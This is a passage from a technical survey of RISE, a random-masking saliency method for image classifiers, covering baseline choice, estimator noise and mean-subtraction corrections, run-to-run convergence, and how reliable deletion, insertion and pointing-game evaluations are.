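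Those examples from four photographs show that the baseline can change what a reader infers from a map, but not how often it does. Brunke and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the available perturbation methods should not be used in practice. Their evidence better supports the narrower rule of computing the map with more than one baseline and trusting the regions that appear every time.

Covert and colleagues argue that hiding part of an image should mean averaging the model's output over everything the hidden part might plausibly contain, given the visible part. They prove that no other way of removing parts is consistent with both the laws of probability and the distribution of real images. Replacing hidden parts with their average value approximates this method if the model is linear and the parts of the image are independent. Neither condition holds for a neural network applied to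 photographs, where neighbouring pixels are strongly related.

### Masked images are unlike training images

Classifiers are trained on ordinary photographs, which rarely have half their area painted over, so their output on a masked image may reflect the mask. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* and measured it by blacking out 16 by 16 pixel patches. ResNet-50 classified a flatworm image with missing patches as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whether the missing patches were important, unimportant or random. When half the patches were removed from many images, its predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of an image was gone, most of its predictions had little to do with the original subject.

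Jain and colleagues then ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours and compared the most important regions for each of the 28 pairs of colours. The regions agreed barely more than those from random explanations. This is worrying because LIME is similar to RISE, but the figures do not apply directly to RISE, which uses larger cells with soft edges.

If masking lowers the target score by the same amount wherever the mask falls, the map's floor drops but the differences between pixels stay the same. Masking harms the map when its effect depends on the mask's position, or when the model stops using the visible parts of the image altogether. We would expect a map to span a range as narrow as 0.016 to 0.023 if the model rarely recognised the object in any masked image.

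Blurring is the gentlest alternative to a flat colour. It adds no hard edges, which is why Petsiuk and colleagues started their insertion test from a blurred image. They rejected blurring for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the coarse detail that remains. A stronger blur removes more. Brunke and colleagues used a standard deviation of 10 pixels and describe the resulting probability of the target class as close to zero, whereas weaker blurs in earlier work could leave it well above zero. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) also used a blur radius of 10, but reports that average confidence was still 0.32 over 2,000 completely blurred images. Features that survive blurring, such as large shapes and colours, would then remain partly visible under every mask, which would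 reduce their contrast in the saliency map.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill each gap with plausible content, so it comes closest to the average that Covert and colleagues recommend. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* tested it by cutting the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filling the hole in four ways. Inpainting removed substantially more of the evidence for the bird than blurring or greying did. But cutting out the whole object is the favourable case, and RISE often hides only half of it. If the front of a cow is still visible, an inpainter may well fill in the back. The score then stays high, and the map reflects what the inpainter has learned about cows as well as what the classifier has learned. Inpainting also adds computation, since 8,000 masks require 8,000 filled images.

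*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared baselines on two criteria: how much information they remove and how far they push the image from the network's usual inputs. The two traded off against each other, and no baseline, including inpainting, did well on both. Most of the baselines were also not neutral, because the model confidently assigned a class to an image containing only the baseline. Picard and colleagues propose generating a baseline that leaves the network's second-to-last layer at zero, which requires access to that layer.

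Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, so a program can drop the hidden patches from the input sequence instead of painting over them. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small vision transformer, it mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) relies on the same property. But dropping patches requires changing the model's forward pass. Someone who can only submit images to a closed model still has to choose a fill, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports no agreement on the best way to erase information.

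### Masks in several colours

Hatakeyama and colleagues extended RISE to use the dependence on the baseline to measure how different colours affect the prediction. Their method, MC-RISE (Multi-Color RISE), hides each cell with probability 0.5 by painting it red, green, blue, white or black at random. It then makes one map per colour. Each pixel's value is the mean score when the pixel has that colour minus the mean score when the original pixel is visible. The sign is the reverse of that in debiased RISE, so a negative value means that painting the pixel that colour lowers the score.

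If all five colours give negative values at a point, the model probably relies on shape or texture there, whereas colour matters if only some do. On a blue traffic sign with a white arrow, every colour lowered the score at the arrow, but green and blue paint raised it at the edge of the sign. Another network had mistaken a "priority road" sign for "no vehicles". The map for the correct class showed that red paint at the centre would have strongly raised that class's score, and Hatakeyama and colleagues suggest that overexposure had washed out the colour.

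They also compared the methods with a version of the deletion test that paints each pixel the colour its map rates as most damaging. For ResNet-50 on traffic signs, MC-RISE scored 0.020 and RISE 0.063 (lower is better), and on ImageNet the scores were 0.098 and 0.105. The test favours a method that supplies colours, so the large gap on traffic signs is weaker evidence than it appears. The small gap on ImageNet is consistent with the maps there, many of which looked much the same in all five colours. Estimating each colour separately also leaves fewer samples for each estimate. With 8,000 masks, a given pixel is red in only about 800, while ordinary RISE hides it in about 4,000.

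## How many masks are needed, and how noisy is the map?

The number of masks a map needs varies greatly from image to image. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 or 8,000 for every photograph, but in a later test, three runs on the same image often gave different maps, even with 32,768 masks each. Part of the noise comes from the formula rather than the model, and a small change to the formula removes that part without extra forward passes.

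### The error of a single cell

Each new set of random masks gives a slightly different map. The standard error of a cell's score is the standard deviation of the estimate over many such repetitions. It is easy to derive for masks of zeros and ones. Let $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1^2$ be the mean and variance of the target score over the masks that show the cell. A mask that shows the cell contributes $f/p$ to the average, and a mask that hides it contributes zero. The contributions have a mean of $\mu_1$ and a mean square of $(\sigma_1^2+\mu_1^2)/p$. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean, and averaging over $N$ independent masks divides it by $N$:

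$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat S) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{\sigma_1^2}{p} + \frac{\mu_1^2(1-p)}{p}\right].$$

The $\sigma_1^2$ term is score noise, which arises because the model's score depends on which other cells happen to be visible. The $\mu_1^2$ term is count noise, the error described above from dividing by the expected number of masks that show the cell instead of the actual number.

The number of masks that leave a given cell visible varies by chance, and this count noise affects the map even if the model's score never changes. Suppose a model returns 0.4 for every image. With 8,000 masks and $p=0.5$, a cell is visible in 4,000 masks on average, with a standard deviation of about 45. Its RISE score therefore varies by about 1.1%, or 0.0045, around 0.4. A colour overlay would show red and blue areas even though the correct map is flat.

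The grass in the toy image above has $\mu_1=0.4$ and $\sigma_1=0.3$. At $p=0.5$ the score noise is $0.18/N$ and the count noise is $0.16/N$, so they are almost equal. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of masks:

| Masks | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.026 |
| 2,000 | 0.013 |
| 8,000 | 0.0065 |
| 32,000 | 0.0033 |

Halving the error takes four times as many masks. A standard error of 0.0065 is small compared with the cow's contrast of 0.2, which is about 30 times larger, but it would make a contrast of 0.01 hard to see. Among 49 cells with the same true score, the highest will typically be a little over two standard errors above their average. With 500 masks, noise alone could therefore create a false peak of nearly 0.06.

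RISE's enlarged masks are less noisy than the formula implies. Bilinear interpolation averages neighbouring cells, which reduces the variance of a pixel's mask value, over all random offsets, to 4/9 of its original size. The count noise shrinks by the same factor. But interpolation also makes every mask a set of soft patches about one cell wide, so the errors form similar patches and can look like real features.

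### Removing the count noise

One correction is to divide each pixel's total by the number of masks that showed it, or by the sum of its mask values if the masks are soft. The variance then falls to about $\sigma_1^2/(Np)$. For the grass, this reduces the standard error at 8,000 masks from 0.0065 to 0.0047.

The other correction is to subtract the mean score $\bar f$ from every score before weighting the masks:

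$$\hat C(\lambda) = \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i(\lambda)\left(f(I\odot M_i)-\bar f\right).$$

The result estimates the contrast. This adjustment subtracts more from the saliency values of pixels that happened to be visible more often, so it can correct the ranking of pixels, which the debiased RISE of Hatakeyama and colleagues leaves unchanged.

The gain is clearest when comparing two cells. At $p=0.5$, a mask shows one of the two cells and hides the other half the time. It then adds $2f$ or $-2f$ to the estimated difference, and otherwise it adds nothing. If neither cell has much influence on the score, the variance of the difference is about

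$$\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]}{N}.$$

Subtracting the mean first replaces $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ with $\mathrm{Var}(f)$. In the toy image, these are 0.25 and 0.09, so about 2,900 masks with the mean subtracted are as good as 8,000 without. Dividing by the visible count gives almost the same benefit, so there is little reason to do both.

For example, the 16 masks drawn from the digits of π happened to leave too much of the image visible, so all four original estimates were too high. Cell A was visible in 11 of the masks instead of the expected eight.

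| | A | B | C | D | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Divided by visible count | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Mean subtracted first | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0 |

Using the visible count lowers the average error from 0.20 to 0.11, while subtracting the mean lowers it to 0.04. Subtracting the mean does better partly because it also removes an error in the floor.

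The remaining error is score noise. Cell C still scores too high because four of the nine masks that showed it also showed both halves of the cow, when on average only a quarter would. Sakowicz calls this saliency misattribution: an irrelevant region is credited with the effect of a relevant region visible at the same time. The error shrinks as the number of masks grows.

Subtracting the mean matters most when the target score varies little compared with its average. Suppose an image-text similarity averages 0.25 over the masked images, with a standard deviation of 0.02. $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ is then 157 times $\mathrm{Var}(f)$, so the original formula would need 157 times as many masks as the mean-subtracted one to rank two weak cells equally well. Log-probabilities of long answers have the same problem, because they can be far below zero but vary only slightly.

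Correlating mask values with scores also removes the means, since correlation subtracts them. *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2023) uses a correlation-based variant, CorrRISE, to find the regions that make a face-recognition model rate two faces as similar or different. The original RISE formula and the version in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* have neither correction.

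### Do repeated runs agree?

Brunke and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. They made three maps of each photograph with ResNet-50, using independent sets of 32,768 masks and otherwise the original settings. They counted a photograph as converged if the Euclidean distance between every pair of its maps was below a fixed threshold. Only 389 photographs converged.

"Converged" here means that the maps agreed closely enough by 32,768 masks. The RISE estimate always approaches its true value as the number of masks grows. Brunke and colleagues acknowledge that more masks might have helped in some cases, but they did not try more because the computation would be impractical.

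The count also depends heavily on the threshold. They chose 2,000 because it was at the peak of their histogram of distances, and they confirmed by eye that it gave good results. A threshold at the peak will usually leave many photographs on both sides, however good or bad the maps are. The unit of distance is also unclear. Two 224 by 224 maps with values between 0 and 1 can be at most 224 apart, so the distances must be on a larger scale. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, a distance of 2,000 would correspond to a typical difference of about 9 per pixel, or 3.5% of the range. The figure of 389 is therefore weak evidence about how many maps would mislead a reader.

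It is better evidence that 8,000 masks can be too few. By the square-root rule, distances at 8,000 masks should be about twice those at 32,768, so fewer photographs would pass. Even for a bull mastiff photograph whose final maps looked nearly identical, some pairs were still over the threshold at 8,000 masks.

The goldfish photograph described above shows how much the required number of masks depends on the keep probability. Its map failed at keep probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.1 it passed, but only as the number of masks approached 32,768. The ten-cell model above behaves similarly. With 32,768 masks, the standard error is about six times each cell's contrast at $p=0.5$, so the noise hides the signal, whereas at $p=0.1$ the contrast is nearly 20 times the standard error.

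Even at $p=0.5$, subtracting the mean would reduce this model's standard error for the gap between a relevant and an irrelevant cell from 0.007 to 0.0002, which is a quarter of the contrast. Brunke and colleagues did not try this, so some of their 611 failures may come from count noise, although a real network's scores vary for many more reasons than the ten-cell model's.

Changing the grid had no consistent effect on how similar the saliency maps from repeated runs were. As Brunke and colleagues made the cells smaller, the maps became less similar for a photograph of a Yorkshire terrier and more similar for one of a pug.

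### Why the 2018 results looked stable

Petsiuk and colleagues (2018) found that RISE's scores varied very little between runs. Over three runs on ImageNet with ResNet50, the average deletion score was 0.1076 (standard deviation 0.0005) and the average insertion score was 0.7267 (standard deviation 0.0006). They also tested how often the map's highest point fell on the labelled object, and took the low standard deviations there as a sign that RISE was robust to the randomness of the masks.

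These figures are averages over a whole dataset, so they are weak evidence of how noisy a single map is. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs. If the errors on different photographs are independent, the error in the average is about 224 times smaller than the typical error on one photograph. A run can therefore produce a good map of one photograph and a poor map of the next with little effect on the dataset average.

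Sakowicz repeated the ResNet50 experiment and reported a deletion score of 0.0988 with a standard deviation of 0.0145, nearly 30 times the original 0.0005. He could not explain the difference. Most likely, his figure is the typical standard deviation between runs for a single photograph. If errors of that size were independent across photographs, the standard deviation of the dataset average would be below 0.0001. The original 0.0005 could arise if each run used the same masks for every photograph, because the errors would then be partly correlated.

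Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledged that sampling sometimes made individual maps noisy, especially when a picture contained objects of varying sizes. In two of the failure cases in their appendix, the map marked the important features but also kept background noise. They attributed this only "in part" to using a subset of the possible masks.

Another experiment by Sakowicz shows how the noise falls. For each photograph, he made seven RISE maps at each of eight combinations of grid size and keep probability. The table gives averages for the 142 photographs with a single object. Similarity is the structural similarity index, which equals 1 when two images are identical. A lower deletion score is better.

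| Masks | Similarity between runs | Deletion score | Spread of deletion score between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.957 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| 250 | 0.982 | 0.111 | 0.030 |
| 500 | 0.991 | 0.105 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.098 | 0.019 |
| 4,000 | 0.999 | 0.091 | 0.013 |

The gap between the similarity index and 1 shrinks about tenfold from 100 to 1,000 masks, as expected if the gap is proportional to the variance. But the index is a lenient measure, since it was already 0.957 at 100 masks, when the deletion score was 37% worse than at 4,000. The spread of the deletion score falls by about a third between 1,000 and 4,000 masks, rather than the half that the square-root rule would suggest. That rule applies to each pixel's value and need not hold for the deletion score, which depends on the order of the pixels.

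### Choosing the masks more carefully

Petsiuk and colleagues suggested sampling fewer masks more intelligently, but left this for future work. This matters most for very large images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) lists the thousands of forward passes per microscope slide among the main practical obstacles to RISE-style methods.

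Complementary masks come in pairs, where the second mask shows what the first one hides. At $p=0.5$ this keeps the distribution of each mask the same, and every cell is visible in exactly half the masks, so there is no count noise. But if one mask shows the object, its complement usually hides it, and the two scores then carry much of the same information. The toy image is small enough to calculate the effect exactly. These are the numbers of masks needed to compare the two grass cells with a standard error of 0.005:

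| Method | Masks needed |
|---|---|
| Original formula | 20,000 |
| Complementary masks | 12,800 |
| Independent masks, mean subtracted first | 7,200 |

Here, complementary masks are better than the original formula but worse than subtracting the mean. They would do better on an image where a mask and its complement tend to score high or low together. They are unsuitable when the keep probability is low, because the complement of a mask that shows 10% of the image shows 90% of it.

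Stratified masks control how often each cell, or each combination of cells, is visible. Showing every cell in the same number of masks removes the count noise, but subtracting the mean already does that. Balancing combinations of cells can also reduce misattribution. In the toy image, eight masks show an even number of cells: none, all four, and each of the six pairs. Cell A is visible in four of them, with scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, which average exactly 0.6. Cell C's scores are 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, which average exactly 0.4. The eight random masks taken from the digits of $e$ had an average error of 0.10.

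The toy result is exact because the score depends on only two cells. A neural network can respond to combinations of many cells, and RISE's random offsets move the cells from mask to mask, so the balance would only be approximate. Low-discrepancy sampling, which covers the range of possible inputs more evenly than random draws, has a similar limitation. Its error can fall almost in proportion to $1/N$ for a smooth function of a few variables, but a mask on a 7 by 7 grid has 49 cells and two offsets, and each cell switches abruptly between hidden and visible. The gain on photographs could therefore be much smaller and would have to be measured.

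Sakowicz tested two changes to the masks. One, described above, excludes grids that are entirely hidden or entirely visible. On a 4 by 4 grid with $p=0.125$, where about 12% of random grids hide everything, this change made the maps converge about 2.5% faster on average.

His other change replaces the squares with irregular polygons, made by scattering random points over the image and assigning each pixel to the nearest one (a Voronoi mesh). On the full ImageNet validation set with ResNet50, the deletion score improved from 0.0988 to 0.0917 and the insertion score from 0.6582 to 0.6659. But the highest point of the map fell on the labelled object slightly less often, in 86.0% of cases instead of 87.3%. Repeated runs produced no more consistent maps than ordinary RISE. The method also needs about 100 different meshes per map, because maps from a single mesh were very inconsistent. The polygons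 may improve some maps, but they do not reduce the number of masks needed.

*Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, 2023) introduces a different change for vision transformers. Its method, Transformer Input Sampling, drops some of the image's tokens after the model has added position information but before the first transformer layer, so the remaining tokens keep their places in the image. As with the dropped patches described above, this avoids a baseline image. The shorter input also makes each forward pass faster, which allows more samples with the same amount of compute. Englebert reports that on ViT and DeiT, the method gets better insertion, deletion and pointing results than existing explanation methods for transformers.

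These results do not show how much of the improvement comes from having more samples, because Transformer Input Sampling also chooses its masks differently from RISE. According to its code page, it builds them from the network's activations, which makes it a white-box method.

### Run it twice

The simplest check is to make two maps with independent masks and compare them. Watching one map settle is not enough, because each new mask changes the running average less. *GeoXplain* (2026), which applies RISE to weather-forecasting models, reports both kinds of comparison. As the number of masks increased from 32 to 1,024, the estimate's correlation with itself rose from about 0.30 to 1.00, while the correlation between independent draws rose from about 0.06 to only 0.68. The test covered nine cases, and the paper calls its results preliminary.

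The correlation between two runs can also give a rough estimate of how many more masks are needed. If the noise variance is proportional to $1/N$, two maps made with $N$ masks each should have a correlation of about

$$r = \frac{1}{1+c/N},$$

where $c$ depends on the image, the model and the settings. In the weather example, a correlation of 0.68 at 1,024 masks gives $c\approx 482$. The formula then predicts 0.06 at 32 masks, which matches the reported value. Reaching a correlation of 0.95 would take about 9,200 masks per map.

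The check does not have to cost anything extra. Someone who planned to use 8,000 masks can proceed as follows:

1. Make two maps with 4,000 independent masks each, using the same settings and subtracting the mean score first.
2. Average each map over the cells of a 7 by 7 grid, because neighbouring pixels carry almost the same information.
3. Compare the rankings of the cells, especially the highest five or ten.
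4. If they agree, average the two maps to get the same result as a single run with 8,000 masks. If they don't, add more masks or treat the disputed regions as unresolved.

The top of the ranking matters more than the correlation over the whole map. In a photograph with one small object, most cells may have almost the same true score, so their order will be random even when both runs rank the object's cells highest.

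Agreement between runs only shows that sampling noise is low. Sakowicz found that higher keep probabilities and stronger blurring of the masks made repeated maps more alike, but could also make the maps less accurate. With a keep probability of $p=1$, every run gives the same flat map after a single mask.

If running more masks takes too much compute, as it may with a large multimodal model, a coarser grid is often the better compromise. Larger cells tend to have more contrast, so they stand out from the noise with fewer masks. In Sakowicz's experience, about 300 masks are usually enough for a coarse grid, while a fine one may need thousands or tens of thousands.

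## How well does RISE perform on image classifiers, and can the tests be trusted?

Two RISE maps can agree and both be wrong, so researchers also test maps for accuracy. In 2018, RISE beat Grad-CAM and LIME on deletion and insertion, the two tests that the RISE paper proposed. In results from 2026, RISE maps changed less than most when the image changed slightly, but they often located objects less well than maps from methods that need less computation. On one industrial dataset, RISE's deletion scores were far worse than Grad-CAM's.

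### Deletion, insertion and the pointing game

Deletion measures how quickly the target score falls as the pixels that the map ranks highest disappear. Petsiuk and colleagues compute it in four steps:

1. Run the model on the complete image and record the target score.
2. Set the next batch of pixels to zero, going from the most to the least important, and record the new score.
3. Repeat until no original pixels are left.
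4. Plot the score against the fraction of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the score fell early. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

In the toy image above, removing the cow before the grass gives scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for a deletion score of 0.25. Removing the grass first gives a deletion score of 0.65. If the blurred copy scores 0.1, as the fully hidden image does, the insertion score is 0.65 when the cow is inserted first and 0.25 when the grass is inserted first.

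Even the best order gives the toy image a deletion score of 0.25, so a score means little unless it is compared with another order's score on the same image and model. A random order is a useful reference, and the toy image's deletion score averages about 0.42 over all 24 possible orders.

Both tests use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. A map that gives the cow 0.6 and the grass 0.4 therefore gets the same scores as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The debiased RISE of Hatakeyama and colleagues ranks the pixels in the same order as ordinary RISE, so it gets exactly the same scores.

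The pointing game, which is older than RISE, checks whether the highest point of a saliency map lies inside a box that a person drew around an object of the target class. It does not run the model again. The score is the percentage of hits, averaged over the object categories.

### The 2018 results

Petsiuk and colleagues ran the deletion and insertion tests on ImageNet's validation images and explained each network's top class. The sliding window in the table is occlusion with a 64 by 64 pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time, which gives 441 positions if the square stays inside the image.

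| Method | Forward passes per map | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 8,000 (VGG16: 4,000) | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 1, plus part of a backward pass | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding window | about 441 | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |

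RISE had the best score in every column, and its lead was clearest on insertion. On VGG16, its deletion lead over LIME was 0.0034, not much more than the standard deviation of 0.0025 across RISE's runs.

RISE used eight times as many samples as LIME on ResNet50. In Sakowicz's runs, described above, cutting RISE from 4,000 masks to 1,000 raised its average deletion score by about 8%. Roughly, the same rise would take RISE's 2018 score from 0.1076 to about 0.116, which is still better than LIME's 0.1217 but leaves less than half its lead. Sakowicz used other grid sizes and only photographs with a single object, so the true effect could differ.

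In Sakowicz's repeat of the ResNet50 experiment, RISE's insertion score was also about 0.07 lower than in 2018, a difference larger than RISE's 2018 lead over Grad-CAM. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the method, network and photographs are the same.

Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE with the pointing game on PASCAL VOC and MSCOCO, two collections of photographs with labelled objects. They ran only RISE themselves and took the other methods' results from an earlier paper that used the same networks. The table gives the percentage of hits for RISE and its two strongest rivals, CAM and c-MWP, which are both white-box methods. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, works only on networks with a particular kind of final layer, which VGG16 lacks. c-MWP traces a prediction back through the network's neurons.

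| Method | VGG16, VOC | VGG16, COCO | ResNet50, VOC | ResNet50, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 87.33 | 50.71 | 88.94 | 55.58 |
| c-MWP | 80.00 | 49.60 | 89.20 | 57.4 |
| CAM | – | – | 90.60 | 58.4 |

RISE scored highest on VGG16, by a clear margin on VOC and a narrow one on COCO. On ResNet50 it came third on both datasets, although on VOC it trailed c-MWP by 0.26 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.61 between RISE's runs. The comparison did not include Grad-CAM.

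### Does hiding pixels in the test give RISE an advantage?

RISE finds important pixels by hiding parts of an image, and the deletion test checks them the same way. In 2018, both even used the same fill for the hidden parts. The test may therefore favour RISE.

The objection is most serious when the missing patches themselves confuse the model. As described above, ResNet-50 classified a flatworm image with missing patches as a crossword puzzle. If hiding one area causes more of this confusion than hiding another, RISE will rank the first area higher. The deletion test causes the same confusion, so it will seem to confirm the ranking even if the first area held no evidence for "flatworm".

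But hiding pixels doesn't guarantee that a method will score well. The sliding window method also hides pixels, and it came last in all four columns of the 2018 table, behind Grad-CAM, which hides none. LIME hides regions too, and its deletion score on ResNet50 was only 0.0015 better than Grad-CAM's.

Brunke and colleagues report a case that is evidence against the objection. They compared a RISE map and a Grad-CAM map of a flamingo photograph on a version of the deletion test, using two fills. RISE scored worse than Grad-CAM when the test used the same fill that had produced the RISE map, and better when the test used a blurred copy of the photograph. This is only one photograph, but it shows that a shared fill does not guarantee RISE a better score.

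### Changing the fill can change the winner

The flamingo result raises a different problem, because the two maps stayed the same and only the fill changed. That experiment used two tests, MoRF ("most relevant first") and LeRF ("least relevant first"). MoRF removes pixels in the same order as deletion but measures the area above the curve, so for a probability it equals 1 minus the deletion score. LeRF removes the least important pixels first. After it removes 70% of the pixels, the most important 30% are still visible, just as they are after insertion restores 30%. The area under the LeRF curve therefore equals the insertion score with the same fill.

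Brunke and colleagues removed one pixel at a time, which takes 50,176 steps on a 224 by 224 image. Scoring a map this way takes about six times as many forward passes as making the map with 8,000 masks.

With the fill held fixed, Grad-CAM did better on a photograph of a chimpanzee and RISE did better on one of a beacon, which may be because each method suits different images. The flamingo result is harder to explain this way, because the two tests disagreed on the same image. With the blurred fill, RISE beat Grad-CAM on MoRF but lost to it on LeRF. These examples show that the better method can change, but not how often it does.

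*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* gives averages over 198 images. The study trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, from 64 by 64 pictures in which each pixel stands for a working chip, a faulty chip or the background. It explained three of the networks with Grad-CAM. For the fourth, a vision transformer called ViT-Tiny, it used Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers. These are the deletion scores, where lower is better:

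| Network | Method | Zero fill | Blurred fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules | Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

ViT-Tiny had by far the best score with zero fill but came third with blurred fill. The study's explanation is that blurring a cluster of faulty chips leaves part of the evidence in place. Zero is the better choice for wafers, where it already means "background", but no pixel value has that meaning in an ordinary photograph. A comparison on photographs is therefore more convincing if the same method wins with several fills.

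The scores also depend on how confident the model is. Brunke and colleagues note that a probability of 0.9 has further to fall than one of 0.4, so confident predictions have more influence on the average. This matters most when comparing networks. In the 2018 table, every method scores better on VGG16 for deletion and on ResNet50 for insertion. Petsiuk and colleagues wrote that the values were better for ResNet50 because it is the better classifier, but only its insertion scores are better. A network that gives higher probabilities throughout will have larger areas on both tests, regardless of how good the maps are.

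### What agreement with human boxes can show

The pointing game hides no pixels, so it avoids the problem of fills. But it measures agreement with human labels rather than faithfulness to the model, so an accurate map of the network that detects cows by the grass may well count as a miss. Petsiuk and colleagues expect a good map to do well only if the classifier has learned to rely on the objects themselves, but people often make a map to find out whether it has.

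The game also uses only one pixel of the map, and hitting a box can be easy. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) drew the smallest box around each object's outline in 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines. The objects were so large that a random point landed in the box about 60% of the time.

A stricter version measures what share of the map's total importance falls inside the object's exact outline. On Swin-B, a transformer, Grad-CAM hit the box in every photograph but placed only 51% of its importance inside the outline, compared with 18% for a random map. Nishankar and colleagues did not compute this measure for RISE, so their evidence on how well RISE locates objects comes only from the box version.

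### RISE in a 2026 benchmark

The photographs were part of a larger comparison of 13 methods on eight networks. One network was ResNet-50, and the other seven were vision transformers of various designs. Every method explained the network's predicted class for the same 1,000 photographs. These are the shares of hits in the pointing game:

| Network | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
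| ViT-B/16 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Swin-B | 0.68 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| MobileViT | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

On ResNet-50, RISE tied for last place among the 11 methods that work on that network. LIME beat it on six of the eight networks and tied with it on another. The ResNet-50 ranking conflicts with the 2018 results, which put RISE close to the best methods on that network.

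Different photographs may explain part of the disagreement, and the number of masks may explain more. Nishankar and colleagues do not state how many masks they used, but each RISE map took 0.67 seconds on average. Scoring 8,000 masks in that time would mean running about 12,000 images per second on one GPU, through networks with up to 88 million parameters. Nishankar and colleagues probably used far fewer masks, which would make the highest point of the map less reliable.

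RISE did much better than Grad-CAM on the two EfficientViT networks, which use a form of attention that needs less computation. On the larger one, Grad-CAM did worse than a random point. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the network's last-layer features, which vary much less across the image than Swin-B's. Grad-CAM builds its map from those features, but RISE does not use them, so it can still work on a design that breaks Grad-CAM's assumptions.

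RISE also had the best average rank for stability. The stability test makes three slightly altered copies of each photograph and records the largest change in the map. RISE scored between 0.19 and 0.44 on all eight networks (lower is better). Grad-CAM ranged from 0.18 to 1.94, and LIME from 1.27 to 3.18. With only eight networks, the difference from RISE was statistically significant for just two methods, LIME and the gradient-based GradientSHAP.

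However, a nearly flat map is also stable. Nishankar and colleagues make this point about Attention Rollout, whose maps for ViT-B/16 scored 0.126 on a measure of concentration where 0 is perfectly flat. RISE's maps scored only 0.023 on the same network, so the same caution applies to them.

The floor described above may be one cause. In the toy image, the Gini coefficient, the kind of measure they used, is 0.1 for the RISE scores and 0.5 once the floor is removed. They say they rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, which should have removed the floor, but values as low as 0.023 are hard to explain unless the floor was still there.

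The benchmark provides little evidence about faithfulness. It did not use deletion or insertion. One of its two faithfulness tests altered 224 pixels at a time, less than half a percent of the image, and compared the change in the output with those pixels' importance. All methods scored close to zero on this test, and the differences between them were no larger than chance would produce.

The other test removed pixels in steps of 448. RISE had the best score on three of the eight networks and a positive score on seven. The differences between methods narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

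Nishankar and colleagues conclude that computationally intensive methods such as RISE bring little practical gain. Their results support this for locating objects on most of the networks they tried, but are much weaker evidence about which method best reflects what a network relies on.

### RISE as a control in an audit

The industrial inspection study used RISE to find out why some explanations score badly. If Grad-CAM does poorly on a network, the cause could be Grad-CAM or the network. The network may, for example, spread its evidence so widely that no map could score well. Because RISE treats every network in the same way, the study made RISE maps for all four, with 4,000 masks each. If the differences between the networks had remained, the cause would probably have been the networks. These are the deletion scores on the wafer pictures, with zero fill:

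| Network | Grad-CAM or Attention Rollout | Random order | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 |

The gap between the best and worst network shrank from 0.323 to 0.039. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* concludes that the original gap came mainly from the explanation methods. On the first two networks, Grad-CAM did about as well as a random order. The maps looked smooth and plausible, so a reader could not have known this from looking at them.

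The conclusion is sound because if RISE finds a deletion order that scores as low as 0.091, then a much better order than Grad-CAM's exists for that network and fill. A high RISE score would be harder to interpret, since it could mean either that the network's evidence is spread out or that RISE failed to find a good order.

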